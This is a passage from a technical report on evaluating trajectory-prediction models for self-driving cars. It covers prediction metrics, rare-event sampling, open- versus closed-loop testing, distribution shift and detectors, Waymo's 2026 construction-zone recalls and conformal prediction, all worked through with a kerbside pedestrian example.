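The equivalent check for regions is coverage, meaning that a 90% region should contain the pedestrian's true position in 90% of cases. Some methods widen the region until its coverage is mathematically guaranteed. A calibrated model can still be uninformative. If 1% of all pedestrians step out, a model that assigns everyone a 1% probability of doing so is perfectly calibrated, but it does not distinguish someone reading a phone from someone about to cross.

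The table gives scores for four models of the kerb scene, where the true chance of a step-out is 1%. The errors in centimetres again assume a three-metre step-out and otherwise perfect paths. The likelihood and calibration scores assume only two possible outcomes, staying and stepping out.

| Model's chance of a step-out | minADE, six random samples | Probability-weighted error | NLL | Calibration error |
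|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.50 cm | 1.50 cm | infinite | 0.010 |
| 0.1% | 1.49 cm | 1.65 cm | 0.070 | 0.009 |
| 1% (correct) | 1.41 cm | 2.97 cm | 0.056 | 0 |
| 5% | 1.10 cm | 8.85 cm | 0.081 | 0.040 |

The minADE scores of the blind model and the correct one differ by less than a millimetre. The probability-weighted error averages the distance over all the predicted paths, weighting each by its probability. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, a Waymo report by Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), uses it because it is more sensitive to the model's coverage of different manoeuvres. In the kerb example, however, the model that never predicts a step-out gets the best score, and the correct model has twice its error.

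NLL and calibration both rank the correct model first. But they also rank the model that understates the danger tenfold above the one that overstates it fivefold, while a safety engineer would prefer the one that overstates it. The NLL gap between the correct model (0.056) and the understating model (0.070) is also hard to notice in the score for a full path. Overstating the spread of a two-dimensional Gaussian by 9% at a single time step raises NLL by the same amount as underestimating the probability of step-outs by a factor of ten.

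Benchmarks mostly use weaker checks. Brier-minFDE, which *SHARP* (2026) defines, adds (1 − p)² to the final position error, where p is the probability the model gave to the closest path. In the kerb example, that term differs between the 1% model and the 0.1% model by less than a tenth of a millimetre on average. Waymo ranks entries by Soft mAP, a precision score averaged over eight types of manoeuvre, from going straight to making a U-turn. Averaging keeps common manoeuvres from dominating the score, but a pedestrian stepping out would be grouped with ordinary walking. The score depends only on the order of the model's confidences, so a developer could square them all, turning a 1% chance into 0.01%, without changing the model's rank.

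*AeroCast* (2026), a paper on predicting the paths of flying obstacles, observes that the probabilities from most predictors that output several futures are tested only indirectly, through best-of-K errors or measures of diversity. *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell, 2026) found that training on negative log-likelihood (NLL) is prone to producing over- or underconfident Gaussian predictions. The theoretical case for NLL assumes unlimited data and a model flexible enough to express the truth. Adding terms for calibration and accuracy to the training objective made the confidence levels more reliable and improved the performance of a planner that used them.

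### How many samples a rare event needs

Even when a model is perfectly calibrated, the samples it gives the planner may not include a step-out. If a step-out has a 1-in-100 chance of occurring, K independent samples all miss it with probability 0.99^K, which is about 94% for K = 6 and 53% for K = 64. Reducing that probability below 5% takes at least 299 samples.

For their distance metrics, Baniodeh and colleagues drew 64 rollouts and clustered them into 12 representative paths, a step they compare to a soft majority vote. In a separate experiment, they varied the number of samples from 8 to 1,024 and reduced each batch to six paths. Accuracy and coverage improved with more samples, but with diminishing returns, and beyond some point a larger model was a better use of the computation. These scores are averages, so a developer concerned about the rare step-out has reason to keep sampling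 long after they have flattened. *Mode-as-Sequence* reports that many industrial systems pass no more than three paths to the planner. Three random draws would miss the step-out 97% of the time.

Some decoders don't draw at random. The *Mode-as-Sequence* model produces its futures in order, conditioning each one on those before it to make repeats less likely. Training counts the first path close enough to the recorded one as correct and pushes the others towards alternatives. *TrajFlow* (2025) also generates several futures in one pass, with confidence scores. The formula 0.99^K does not apply to either model, because in a given scene the decoder either includes a step-out or omits it, and running it again gives the same result. Only a test on real step-outs can show whether this is better or worse than random sampling. It could be much better, since one path is enough to cover "stays" and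 five are left over, but it could be worse if variations in walking speed fill all five in every scene of a certain kind.

Developers can also make sure that rare behaviours are sampled. In a model like Trajectron++, which has 25 hidden behaviour types, the software can decode every type once instead of drawing types at random. It can also deliberately draw half the samples from step-outs and give each sample the weight p/q, where p is the model's probability and q is the rate at which the software sampled it. Only 1.6% of batches of six then contain no step-out. With eleven samples, the chance of omission falls below the 0.05% in the kerb safety case, which took 757 ordinary samples. The weights still depend on the model's own probabilities, so they don't correct a tenfold error in the 1% it assigns to a step-out. But the planner at least receives the path, and its designers can decide how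 cautiously to treat it.

### Several road users at once

Early competitions scored each road user separately, according to *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (2026). Such scores cannot detect impossible combinations. If a model predicts each road user separately and lists "goes" and "waits" for both a car and a pedestrian at a crossing, minADE finds a close match for each whatever happens, even though the lists also allow for both going at once.

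A joint metric has to pick one future for the whole scene. For M road users, Waymo's definition is

joint minADE = minₖ (1/M) Σⱼ (1/T) Σₜ ‖ŷₖⱼ(t) − yⱼ(t)‖.

The minimum is now outside the sum over road users j, so the same k must fit all of them. Waymo also reports an overlap rate, the share of scenes in which the most confident prediction has a road user overlapping another object. This check doesn't require the prediction to match the recorded future, and it catches many impossible scenes.

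Joint prediction makes the sampling problem harder. If a pedestrian has a 1% chance of stepping out in front of a vehicle, and that vehicle independently has a 10% chance of being tailgated, the probability of both is 0.001. A developer would need 2,995 random samples to have a 95% chance of seeing this combination at least once. Combining separate predictions does not solve the problem, because six paths for each of eight road users make about 1.7 million combinations, most of which are never seen on a road.

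### Do open-loop scores predict driving?

All the metrics so far are open-loop, meaning that the model's output does not change what happens next, as it would in a closed-loop test. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives structural reasons why the two kinds of test can disagree. An open-loop test covers only situations the recorded driver encountered. If that driver had already slowed for a pedestrian, the test never has the planner travelling at 50 km/h when the pedestrian steps out. Open-loop scores also often penalise valid alternatives and leave out the reactions of other road users. Closed-loop scores depend on the controller and the simulator.

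The evidence against using plain distance errors as a test is fairly strong. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) ran 83 planners, 37 rule-based and 46 learned, through the nuPlan simulator. Average displacement error had almost no correlation with the closed-loop score. An open-loop score that checks a four-second plan for collisions, lane departures and progress had a correlation of 0.83 with the closed-loop score.

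A second stage raised this to 0.89. Before the evaluation, software renders camera views from positions around the point the human driver reached after four seconds, up to two metres to either side and at various distances ahead. The planner must plan again from each view, and views near where its first plan ended count for more. The test therefore measures whether the planner can recover from small errors, and it uses about a sixth of the simulator interactions.

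*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a Bosch study, compared published results on two benchmarks. NAVSIM scores plans against recorded, non-reactive traffic, while Bench2Drive runs complete routes with reactive traffic in the CARLA simulator. For seven methods, the rank correlation between distance error and closed-loop driving score was −0.36. A negative correlation is expected, but seven methods are too few to distinguish this value from zero. For eight methods with a combined NAVSIM score, the rank correlation between that score and the closed-loop score was 0.90. The collision component alone reached only 0.45, compared with 0.83 for progress along the route. *iPad* (2025) found that, across 20 checkpoints of one system, better open-loop collision scores went with worse closed-loop driving.

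This does not show that avoiding collisions is unimportant, because the eight methods all scored between 97.8 and 99.5 out of 100 on collisions, leaving little difference to rank them by. The closed-loop score also measures more than safety. Under one of Bench2Drive's two scoring protocols, a collision with a pedestrian multiplies the score by 0.5 and each penalty for driving too slowly multiplies it by 0.7, so two slow-driving penalties lower the score slightly more than hitting a pedestrian does. SafeDrive had the best collision score but came fifth of eight in closed loop, which Wang and colleagues attribute mainly to slow-driving penalties. However, they also report that the protocol used for these eight scores moves such penalties into a separate measure, so the cause remains uncertain.

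Unlike those studies, which tested planners, Bouzidi and colleagues tested prediction modules by pairing each one with two planners in 50 interactive nuPlan scenes. The first planner uses only the most probable path for each road user. The second, a contingency planner, prepares different responses to several possible futures and delays the choice between them. The table shows some of their results, with nuPlan scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

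| Predictor | Open-loop minADE | Score, single-path planner | Score, contingency planner | Collisions, contingency planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect foresight | 0 m | 0.746 | 0.881 | 2% |
| Wayformer | 0.50 m | 0.654 | 0.837 | 6% |
| MTR | 0.60 m | 0.697 | 0.818 | 8% |
| MTR-Mini | 0.64 m | 0.697 | 0.850 | 2% |
| Simple kinematics | 2.23–3.89 m | 0.697 | 0.748 | 4% |

With the contingency planner, MTR-Mini produced the best driving of all the learned predictors, although it has 86% fewer parameters than MTR and a larger open-loop error. With the single-path planner, simple kinematics did as well as any network. Even with perfect predictions, the single-path planner had collisions in 12% of scenes, compared with 2% for the contingency planner. The choice of planner therefore mattered more than most differences between predictors. It matters at the kerb because a pedestrian's most probable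 path always stays on the pavement, so a single-path planner ignores the possibility of the pedestrian stepping out, however well the network predicts it.

Bouzidi and colleagues also found that some predictors switch between different predicted futures from one moment to the next, which made the single-path planner drive jerkily. Benchmarks that use one prediction per scene cannot detect this. The study tested only 50 scenes, so the difference between collision rates of 2% and 8% is three collisions. The other road users also replayed their recorded movements without reacting to the car.

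Baniodeh and colleagues offer the main counterevidence, concluding that open-loop performance can be a good proxy for closed-loop performance. They trained one family of models at many sizes on 447,000 hours of human driving, and both open-loop errors and closed-loop failures fell as training computation grew. They suggest that earlier studies compared models that differed in too many ways at once, including architecture, size and training objective. Their comparison is better controlled than the others. However, they counted a closed-loop run as a failure if the car collided or made much more or much less progress than the human driver. The two progress conditions measure imitation, as does the training loss, so some agreement between open-loop and closed-loop results was to be expected.

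The two sets of findings are compatible. A developer who enlarges one design can reasonably use open-loop scores to check whether training is going well, but they are a poor guide to which of two different designs will drive better. Open-loop scores do not give a collision rate in either case. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* recommends at least one test on real recordings and one closed-loop test with reactive traffic. The realism of the simulated road users limits how informative the closed-loop test is.

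### Weighting errors by their effect on the planner

A one-metre prediction error should not count equally everywhere, because its effect on the planner depends on where it occurs. An error of that size in a pedestrian's predicted position is harmless behind the car but could be fatal in front of it. *Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Vehicles* describes planning-informed versions of the distance errors, called piADE and piFDE, which Ivanovic and Pavone proposed in 2021. They weight the prediction error for each road user by how sensitive the planner's cost is to that prediction.

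Weighting prediction errors by the planner's sensitivity brings the score closer to risk, but it ties the result to one planner, so a new planner needs a new evaluation. The weighting can also overlook a pedestrian who steps off the kerb when the model predicted they would stay on the pavement. If the software computes the sensitivity from the predicted path, that pedestrian may barely affect the planner's cost, and the missed step-out gets a low weight. Testers would have to compute the weight from the recorded path as well.

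Waymo has used human judgement to test planning. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents 4,021 driving segments of kinds that make up less than 0.03% of driving. For a chosen moment in a segment, expert raters scored three possible five-second paths from 0 to 10, and a model scores well if its plan is close to a highly rated path. A planner can therefore score well for a sensible swerve that the recorded driver did not make. Automatic collision scores work poorly in such scenes because they need labelled positions for things like a flock of birds. The ratings are still opinions about a proposed path, since nobody observes what would have happened if the car had followed it.

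### What a leaderboard rank is worth

The results below come from *Mode-as-Sequence*, published in May 2026, and all use six predicted futures. According to its *Challenges* page, Waymo is holding no formal competitions in 2026 but is keeping its leaderboards open, so newer entries may exist.

| Benchmark | Entry | minADE | minFDE | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, separate prediction | MTR v3 (uses lidar) | 0.56 m | 1.11 m | 11% |
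| Waymo, separate prediction | ModeSeq | 0.57 m | 1.18 m | 12% |
| Waymo, joint prediction of two road users | Parallel ModeSeq | 0.77 m | 1.69 m | 38% |
| Argoverse 2, separate prediction | ModeSeq | 0.63 m | 1.26 m | 14% |

In the joint task, the miss rate rises to 49% when a cyclist is involved, and 19% of the most confident predictions contain an overlap. Part of the gap between 12% and 38% arises because Waymo selects the pairs for interesting interaction. In planning, the best methods in the comparison by Wang and colleagues completed about 70% of Bench2Drive's routes without an infraction.

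A good benchmark rank gives a safety case some support, because it is evidence that a type of network can learn ordinary traffic behaviour from data. Waymo hides the recorded futures of its test set and limits submissions, which makes results hard to fake and allows a fair comparison between designs. A bad result can also count against a system, and a developer would need to explain a predictor that misses half the interactions with cyclists.

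A good leaderboard score is almost no evidence that a step-out path, in which the pedestrian steps into the road, reaches the planner in 99.95% of the relevant passes. The overall miss rate mixes harmless errors with dangerous ones. If step-outs make up 1% of pedestrian scenes, missing all of them adds at most one percentage point. The leaderboard entry may also combine several networks and be too slow for a car, while the vehicle runs a smaller distilled version with different sensors, a different clustering rule and perhaps three predicted paths instead of the six the benchmark allowed. The test scenes may also differ from the operational design domain (ODD), and *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same metrics worsen when testers hold out whole kinds of scene.

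Recorded data can support the kerb claim if the test is narrowed to whether the planner receives a path into the road early enough to slow the car. The developer would run the deployed release, with its real sampler and its real limit on the number of paths, on every step-out recorded in the ODD. The result is the share of step-outs for which such a path arrived in time, reported next to the share of uneventful kerb scenes in which the planner also received one. An open-loop test is reasonable here because the claim concerns what the planner receives. Showing that the car then slows down requires closed-loop evidence. Some pedestrians in the recordings stepped out only because the recording car had already slowed for them, and no metric removes this bias.

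## Distribution shift in driving

Recorded step-outs are good evidence about future driving only while the streets ahead resemble the streets in the recordings. Let x be the observed scene and y what the road users do next. Distribution shift means that p_train(x, y), the distribution behind the training or test data, differs from p_use(x, y), the one the vehicle meets. Since

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x),

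the difference can lie in the scenes, in the behaviour that follows a given scene, or in both.

### Where the difference comes from

Input shift, which statisticians call covariate shift, changes p(x) but leaves p(y | x) unchanged. It can come from a new city, from snow, or from a new lidar unit that produces different data on the same street. Suppose 0.2% of pedestrians looking at a phone step out, and 5% of those watching the traffic do. If one in six is watching the traffic, the overall rate is 1%, as in the kerb example. Outside a station where half of them are watching, it rises to 2.6%, although neither group behaves differently. A model that learned the two rates separately is still correct, but a rule that gives everyone 1% is now badly wrong. For a network, the danger is in scenes with few training examples, where its output is largely extrapolation.

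Behaviour shift, or concept shift, changes p(y | x). Suppose the car moves to a city where drivers usually stop for anyone at the kerb. The pedestrians look the same to the sensors, but 5% of them step out instead of 1% because they expect the car to yield. A new traffic law could have the same effect overnight. More recordings from the original city would not help, because the people in them follow that city's custom.

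The vehicle can also cause shift. Both the scenes and the behaviour depend on how the car drives, so the distribution is p_π(x, y), where π is the driving policy. Each release can change the policy, and with it the distribution. If the car drifts half a metre towards the kerb, it reaches positions that human drivers in the training data rarely occupied. If it always slows early, pedestrians may learn to step out in front of it. Developers can't record this effect in advance because it doesn't exist until the release is driving.

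Testers can correct for input shift by weighting each recorded scene x by p_use(x)/p_train(x), provided the recordings include the kinds of scenes that occur in use. The weights do not correct for a change in how road users behave in a given scene. Moving to a new city usually brings both changes, and either can invalidate the coverage guarantee of a calibrated prediction region.

### The ODD and the training data

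The manufacturer decides what the ODD contains, while the training distribution depends on what its vehicles happened to record. The two need not match.

| | Common in the training data | Rare or missing in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the ODD | A pedestrian waiting at a kerb in daylight | A barbecue grill dropping off a truck |
| Outside the ODD | Snow that test drivers recorded but the company does not yet allow | A country where the fleet has never driven |

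An ADS should not drive outside its ODD, so the developer needs a reliable way to detect the boundary. The manufacturer has claimed that the system can cope with conditions inside the ODD, so it must handle even the rare ones. For example, a stopped school bus, the subject of an earlier Waymo recall, is an ordinary part of city driving even if the training data contain few of them.

In California, the manufacturer names the ODD in its permit application. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the permit if it is satisfied that the vehicles pose no unreasonable risk, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). The manufacturer needs new approval before expanding the area. In November 2025, the DMV approved additional parts of northern and southern California for Waymo, and a new vehicle, the Ojai. New streets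 and a new vehicle can each cause input shift, which the approval does not measure. Shift can also occur without a change to the ODD, for example when a new type of scooter becomes popular.

### Waymo's construction-zone recall

CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis in June 2026 after their software repeatedly failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones. The public record does not establish that distribution shift caused these failures, although they look like a clear case of it.

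Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026) covers 3,871 vehicles and describes 13 events. Six took place in Phoenix in April, when vehicles drove past ramp-closure signs into pre-planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones of a closed lane into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo said the system failed to recognise the construction zone, wrongly gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The form's separate field for the cause is blank.

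If the vehicle failed to recognise the zone, the cause could be input shift, since such closures may be rare in the training data, but it could equally be a network that learned them badly despite having plenty of examples. If the fault was instead a wrong priority, the vehicle could have identified every cone correctly and still driven between them because the planner rated another hazard as worse, and more pictures of cones would not fix that. To show that shift was the cause, Waymo would have to report how often similar closures occurred in its training data and how well the same release handled familiar ones. The filing contains neither figure. It also does not mention a prediction module or a generative model, so it gives no grounds for blaming one.

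It is also unclear whether the vehicles had left their ODD. The recall covers vehicles capable of driverless freeway operation, and Waymo had begun offering freeway rides to the public the previous November. Roadworks are a foreseeable part of freeway driving. If the ODD did exclude them, the vehicles still had to detect that they were about to leave it.

The remedy addressed both of the reasons Waymo gave. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight relative to other hazards, and slows the vehicle when it may be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned zones in advance. Every driverless vehicle had the update by 29 June, and public freeway rides began to return on 29 July, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026).

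The problem recurred on 5 November, when three vehicles entered a construction closure on US Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing "recurring incursions", according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). Waymo also paused freeway driving in the rest of the country. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas.

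A second recall followed, of 4,488 vehicles. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none with a collision or injury. At the end of November Waymo was still working on a final remedy. The June update had clearly not solved the problem. It may have made such incidents rarer, but nobody can tell without knowing how many freeway miles were driven before and after the update.

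### How far predictors degrade

Researchers can study shift more cleanly in a dataset because they choose which scenes to withhold from training. Navarro and colleagues built the ControlledShifts benchmark by re-splitting about 45,000 scenes from Waymo's public motion dataset. A characterisation function c describes each scene, for example by a count or the structure of its road network. A splitting function f then reserves the most extreme 15% of scenes for testing only. Models train on 70% of the scenes and are validated on the other 15%, which are similar to the training scenes. Changing c produces a different shift without new recordings.

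The BackgroundAgents benchmark uses human labels that identify which road users affect the automated vehicle's behaviour. It withholds the scenes with the most road users labelled irrelevant, then deletes those road users from the test scenes. The deletion would not change an ideal predictor's output. EgoSafeShift scores scenes by how much danger the automated vehicle must anticipate and withholds the 15% with the highest scores. Environments turns each map into a graph, clusters the graphs and withholds the most distinct clusters. These are mostly long, straight corridors, so the models are trained on complicated junctions and tested on simpler roads.

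Navarro and colleagues tested four well-known predictors and a naive one that receives only the vehicle's past path. The table shows how much the final position error (minFDE, best of six paths) changed between familiar and withheld scenes. The last column gives the collision rate, which here means the share of scenes in which a predicted path comes within 25 cm of another road user's recorded path.

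| Model | Parameters | BackgroundAgents | EgoSafeShift | Environments | Collision rate, EgoSafeShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.6 million | +12% | +3% | −5% | 4.9% → 5.3% |
| AutoBot | 1.5 million | +27% | +21% | +37% | 2.2% → 3.2% |
| SceneTransformer | 7.6 million | +23% | +8% | +17% | 6.4% → 7.8% |
| Wayformer | 15.1 million | +21% | +11% | +8% | 5.2% → 6.6% |
| MTR (reduced) | 27.2 million | +21% | +11% | +8% | 5.5% → 7.0% |

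The same error changed by at most 1.3% with an ordinary random split. Wayformer's 11% change under EgoSafeShift amounts to only 24 cm, but its collision rate rose by 27%. The miss rate barely changed for any model in that benchmark, so a tester who tracked only that metric would have overlooked the change.

Part of the loss may occur because the test scenes are harder, not because they are unfamiliar. EgoSafeShift withholds the scenes that require the most anticipation, and a model might do worse on them even if it had trained on many similar ones. BackgroundAgents changes two things at once, since its test scenes are the most crowded and also have road users missing. Environments gives the most convincing evidence that shift does harm. The naive predictor's error fell on the withheld roads, which suggests that they are easier, yet the error of all four learned models rose.

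The benchmark also summarizes the results in two scores, "quality" and "stability". Both divide a reference error by the model's own error, combine familiar and withheld scenes with a geometric mean, and average over the metrics. The reference error comes from the naive predictor for quality and from the same model trained on a random split for stability. Wayformer had the best quality, but the naive predictor had the best stability because it had little accuracy to lose. A high stability score is therefore weak evidence in a safety case on its own.

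These shifts are still mild. All the scenes come from one dataset, with no new city, weather or sensor, and the benchmark does not test for changes in driving customs. Navarro and colleagues also trained each model only once per benchmark, so the smaller differences between models could be due to chance.

### How a shift detector works

A shift detector computes a number from the current scene and raises an alarm when the number exceeds a threshold. Some detectors measure how much several networks disagree. Others measure how badly a network reconstructs its own input, or how far the scene's internal representation lies from those of the training scenes. The most direct signal would be the prediction error, but the car cannot compute it until the future has happened. De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026), in *Forecasting the Past*, get round this by making the network predict something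 the car has already seen:

1. They take a trained predictor and freeze its encoder, the part that turns a scene into an internal representation. The original predictions therefore stay the same.
2. They cut a road user's observed path in two and stretch the first half to the length the encoder expects.
3. They train an additional decoder to predict the second half from the encoded first half, with the loss L = −log p(second half | first half).
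4. In use, the software computes L for the path it has just observed, and then the gradient of L with respect to h, the input to the decoder's last layer. The alarm score is S = ‖∇ₕL‖₂.

The score measures how much the internal representation would have to change to fit what the road user just did. The loss itself was hardly better than chance as an alarm, scoring 51% on the measure below, compared with 71% for its gradient.

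That measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar scene gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. A value of 50% is no better than chance, and 100% is perfect separation. The table compares the method with the best alternative in each test.

| Test data | What counts as unfamiliar | Gradient method | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts | New cities, rain, sleet and snow | 71.0% | 56.8% |
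| Argoverse | Right turns | 71.3% | 61.0% |
| Argoverse | Left turns | 70.3% | 55.2% |
| Argoverse | High speeds | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Highway simulator, merge | Collision one second away | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Highway simulator, intersection | Collision one second away | 96.1% | 67.9% |
| Highway simulator, roundabout | Collision one second away | 95.8% | 91.1% |

Shifts is the most relevant of these because it contains real changes in place and weather. It has 388,406 sequences for training and 36,804 for testing. For Argoverse, De Vita and colleagues created the shift themselves by removing a manoeuvre from the training data. The simulator results are much better, but they come from a simple environment and a balanced set of 1,000 safe and 1,000 collision episodes. Computing the score took 3 to 4 milliseconds, which is fast enough for a car.

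De Vita and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate at any fixed threshold, which a developer would need. A developer could make a rough estimate by assuming that the scores for familiar and unfamiliar scenes follow two bell curves of equal width. With an AUROC of 71%, a threshold that raises a false alarm in 5% of familiar scenes would then catch only about 19% of unfamiliar ones. To catch 90% of unfamiliar scenes, the detector would also raise false alarms in about 69% of familiar ones. If only one scene in 1,000 is unfamiliar, the 5% threshold would give about 19 correct alarms and 5,000 false ones in every 100,000 scenes.

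On Argoverse, the unfamiliar paths often had lower scores than the familiar ones. De Vita and colleagues suspect that training had not converged properly after they removed so many paths. In such cases, an alarm triggered by high scores would flag the wrong scenes, and a developer would need examples of the shift to know whether high or low scores should trigger it.

The method would not help with the pedestrian at the kerb either. Five seconds of standing still is easy to predict, so the score is likely to be low whether or not the pedestrian is about to step out. Because the method detects unfamiliar movement, it can miss a rare outcome that follows a familiar scene.

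### Why no detector covers everything

Better methods will improve on these figures, but there is a limit to what they can promise. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, proved that no training method can succeed against every possible kind of unfamiliar input. In their setting, the training data contain only familiar examples, and the method must choose a detector h from a fixed family. Let α be the share of unfamiliar inputs in use, R_in(h) the error rate on familiar inputs, including false alarms, and R_out(h) the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector misses. The overall risk is

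R(h) = (1 − α) · R_in(h) + α · R_out(h).

A method succeeds if, as the number of familiar examples grows, this risk approaches the lowest that any detector in the family can achieve, whatever the unfamiliar inputs are.

The familiar examples carry no information about α, so the same detector has to be nearly optimal for every α. It needs the lowest possible R_in when α is close to 0 and the lowest possible R_out when α is close to 1, so it must reach both minima at once. If some unfamiliar inputs look exactly like familiar ones, a detector can avoid all false alarms by never raising an alarm, or all misses by always raising one, but it cannot avoid both. If the unfamiliar inputs can have any distribution, learning fails for every family containing at least two detectors that disagree about some input.

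Behaviour shift is an extreme case of this overlap. In the city where pedestrians expect cars to yield, x looks the same as before, so a detector that examines only x cannot detect the shift. The developer has to compare predictions with what people then did, which takes time because reliably detecting even a doubling of the step-out rate, from 1% to 2%, would require more than 1,000 kerb scenes.

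Fang and colleagues show that even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap, learning fails if a family of detectors has limited complexity (a finite VC dimension) and there is no upper bound on how many inputs its detectors can accept as familiar. The unfamiliar inputs can then lie among the familiar ones in a pattern too complex for any detector in the family to separate.

Stronger assumptions make learning possible again. One set requires a finite number of possible inputs, no overlap between familiar and unfamiliar ones, and a family of detectors flexible enough to separate any group of inputs from the rest. With enough data, the method eventually encounters every familiar input and can reject everything else. This doesn't help in practice with camera images, because the number of possible images is finite but far too large to collect. Another set requires that familiar and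 unfamiliar inputs together fill a bounded region, with a density that stays between fixed limits, and that some detector in a family of limited complexity separates them perfectly. The unfamiliar inputs then cannot all lie in a tiny gap between training examples.

Nobody can verify such an assumption for everything a car might meet, but a developer can name particular shifts, such as fog, a dirty lidar or a coned-off lane, and measure the detector's misses and false alarms on each. The safety case can then claim that the detector recognizes those shifts with the measured error rates, but it needs another argument for any other shifts.

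### What the car can do after an alarm

The mildest response is to slow down, which shortens the stopping distance. The planner can also replace the network's predictions with a cautious rule, such as treating everyone near the kerb as someone who may step out. Some false alarms are acceptable with either response. A car that passes 100 kerb scenes an hour with a 5% false-alarm rate would slow down needlessly five times an hour, which passengers might accept. They would be less likely to accept five needless stops, and a following driver could hit the car.

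Timing matters as much as accuracy. The simulator tests measured the score one second before impact. With the delay and braking assumed in the kerb example, a car at 50 km/h would still be doing about 37 km/h when the collision was due. Such a late warning makes the crash less severe but often can't prevent it.

Stopping is sometimes necessary, and the developer has to decide in advance where it is safe. In May 2026 Waymo filed a recall because on faster roads its vehicles might slow but not stop after detecting a potentially impassable flooded lane, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The problem was how the vehicles responded to a hazard they had detected. On a freeway, stopping in a live lane creates a new danger, so the car may have to continue slowly to an exit or a safe shoulder. It can also request help from a remote worker, which Waymo's June remedy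 made more widely available in construction zones, but it must behave safely while it waits.

The company can also respond by restricting where or in what conditions its whole fleet drives, as Waymo did after the freeway events in April, May and November. This works even when the onboard detector has missed the shift, because staff can recognise a pattern across several vehicles. But vehicles running the same release are likely to make the same mistake. On 18 May, seven of them entered the construction lanes before Waymo's safety committee met the next day.

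## What mathematical guarantees cover

The error rates of a predictor or shift detector describe recorded scenes, whereas a mathematical guarantee applies to the next scene if its assumptions hold. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, uses recorded errors to construct a region that contains the true outcome with a chosen probability. Formal verification proves that a network's output meets a condition for every input in a defined set.

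### Split conformal prediction

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe a procedure that works with any trained model:

1. Hold out some scenes from training, for example 999 of them. These are the calibration scenes.
2. Give each one a score that grows as the prediction gets worse. The simplest score is the distance between the predicted and the recorded position.
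3. Sort the scores and take the one at position ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉, where n is the number of calibration scenes and α the accepted error level. For n = 999 and α = 0.01 this is 0.99 × 1,000 = 990, so the 990th smallest score becomes the threshold q.
4. In each new scene, draw a region containing every outcome whose score would be at most q. If the score is a distance, the region is a disc of radius q around the predicted position.

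The region contains the true position at least 99% of the time if the new scene and the 999 calibration scenes all arose in the same way. The new scene's score is unknown, but under this assumption it is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 1,000 among all the scores. It exceeds q only if at least 990 calibration scores lie below it, which means a rank of 991 or higher. Ten of the 1,000 ranks are that high, so the chance of a miss is at most 1%, and ties can only lower it.

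"Arose in the same way" refers to exchangeability, the assumption that every ordering of the 1,000 scenes is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy it, but a thousand consecutive frames from one drive followed by a frame from another city do not. The proof assumes nothing about the network, though a poor predictor produces a large region. A retrained network produces different scores, so it needs a new calibration.

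A generative predictor needs a score that accepts several futures. One choice is

s(x, y) = minₖ maxₜ ‖ŷₖ(t) − y(t)‖ / σₜ,

where ŷₖ is the k-th sampled path and σₜ a fixed scale that grows with time. The maximum makes the guarantee hold for the whole path at once, and the minimum produces a separate tube around each sampled path. If one sample steps off the kerb, one of the tubes enters the road.

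The method achieves the coverage it guarantees when the assumption holds. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) applied it to two versions of a highway predictor whose uncertainty estimates had missed a 95% coverage target. After calibration, coverage closely matched the target.

The 99% is an average over calibration sets as well as new scenes, so a particular calibration set can deliver less. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with an image classifier, 1,000 calibration images and a 90% target. Coverage averaged 90.1% over 1,000 repetitions, but only 54.7% of the calibration sets reached 90%. With 999 driving scenes and a 99% target, about 46% of calibration sets would fall short, usually by a fraction of a percentage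 point. A developer has only one calibration set, but can be at least 95% confident that it delivers 99% coverage by using the 995th smallest score as the threshold instead of the 990th.

### A 99% region can miss every step-out

Suppose all the calibration scenes are kerb scenes and the predictor's paths always stay on the pavement. Pedestrians who stay move by at most 20 cm, and those who step out move three metres. If at most nine of the 999 scenes are step-outs, the 990th smallest distance comes from a pedestrian who stayed. The predicted region is then a disc with a radius of at most 20 cm, which misses every step-out but still covers 99% of pedestrians. With ten or more step-outs, the 990th smallest distance comes from a step-out, and the radius grows to three metres. The disc around anyone standing two metres from the lane then reaches a metre into it, so the car has to slow at every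 kerb. The guarantee holds in both cases, but one more step-out in the calibration data can change the radius from 20 cm to three metres.

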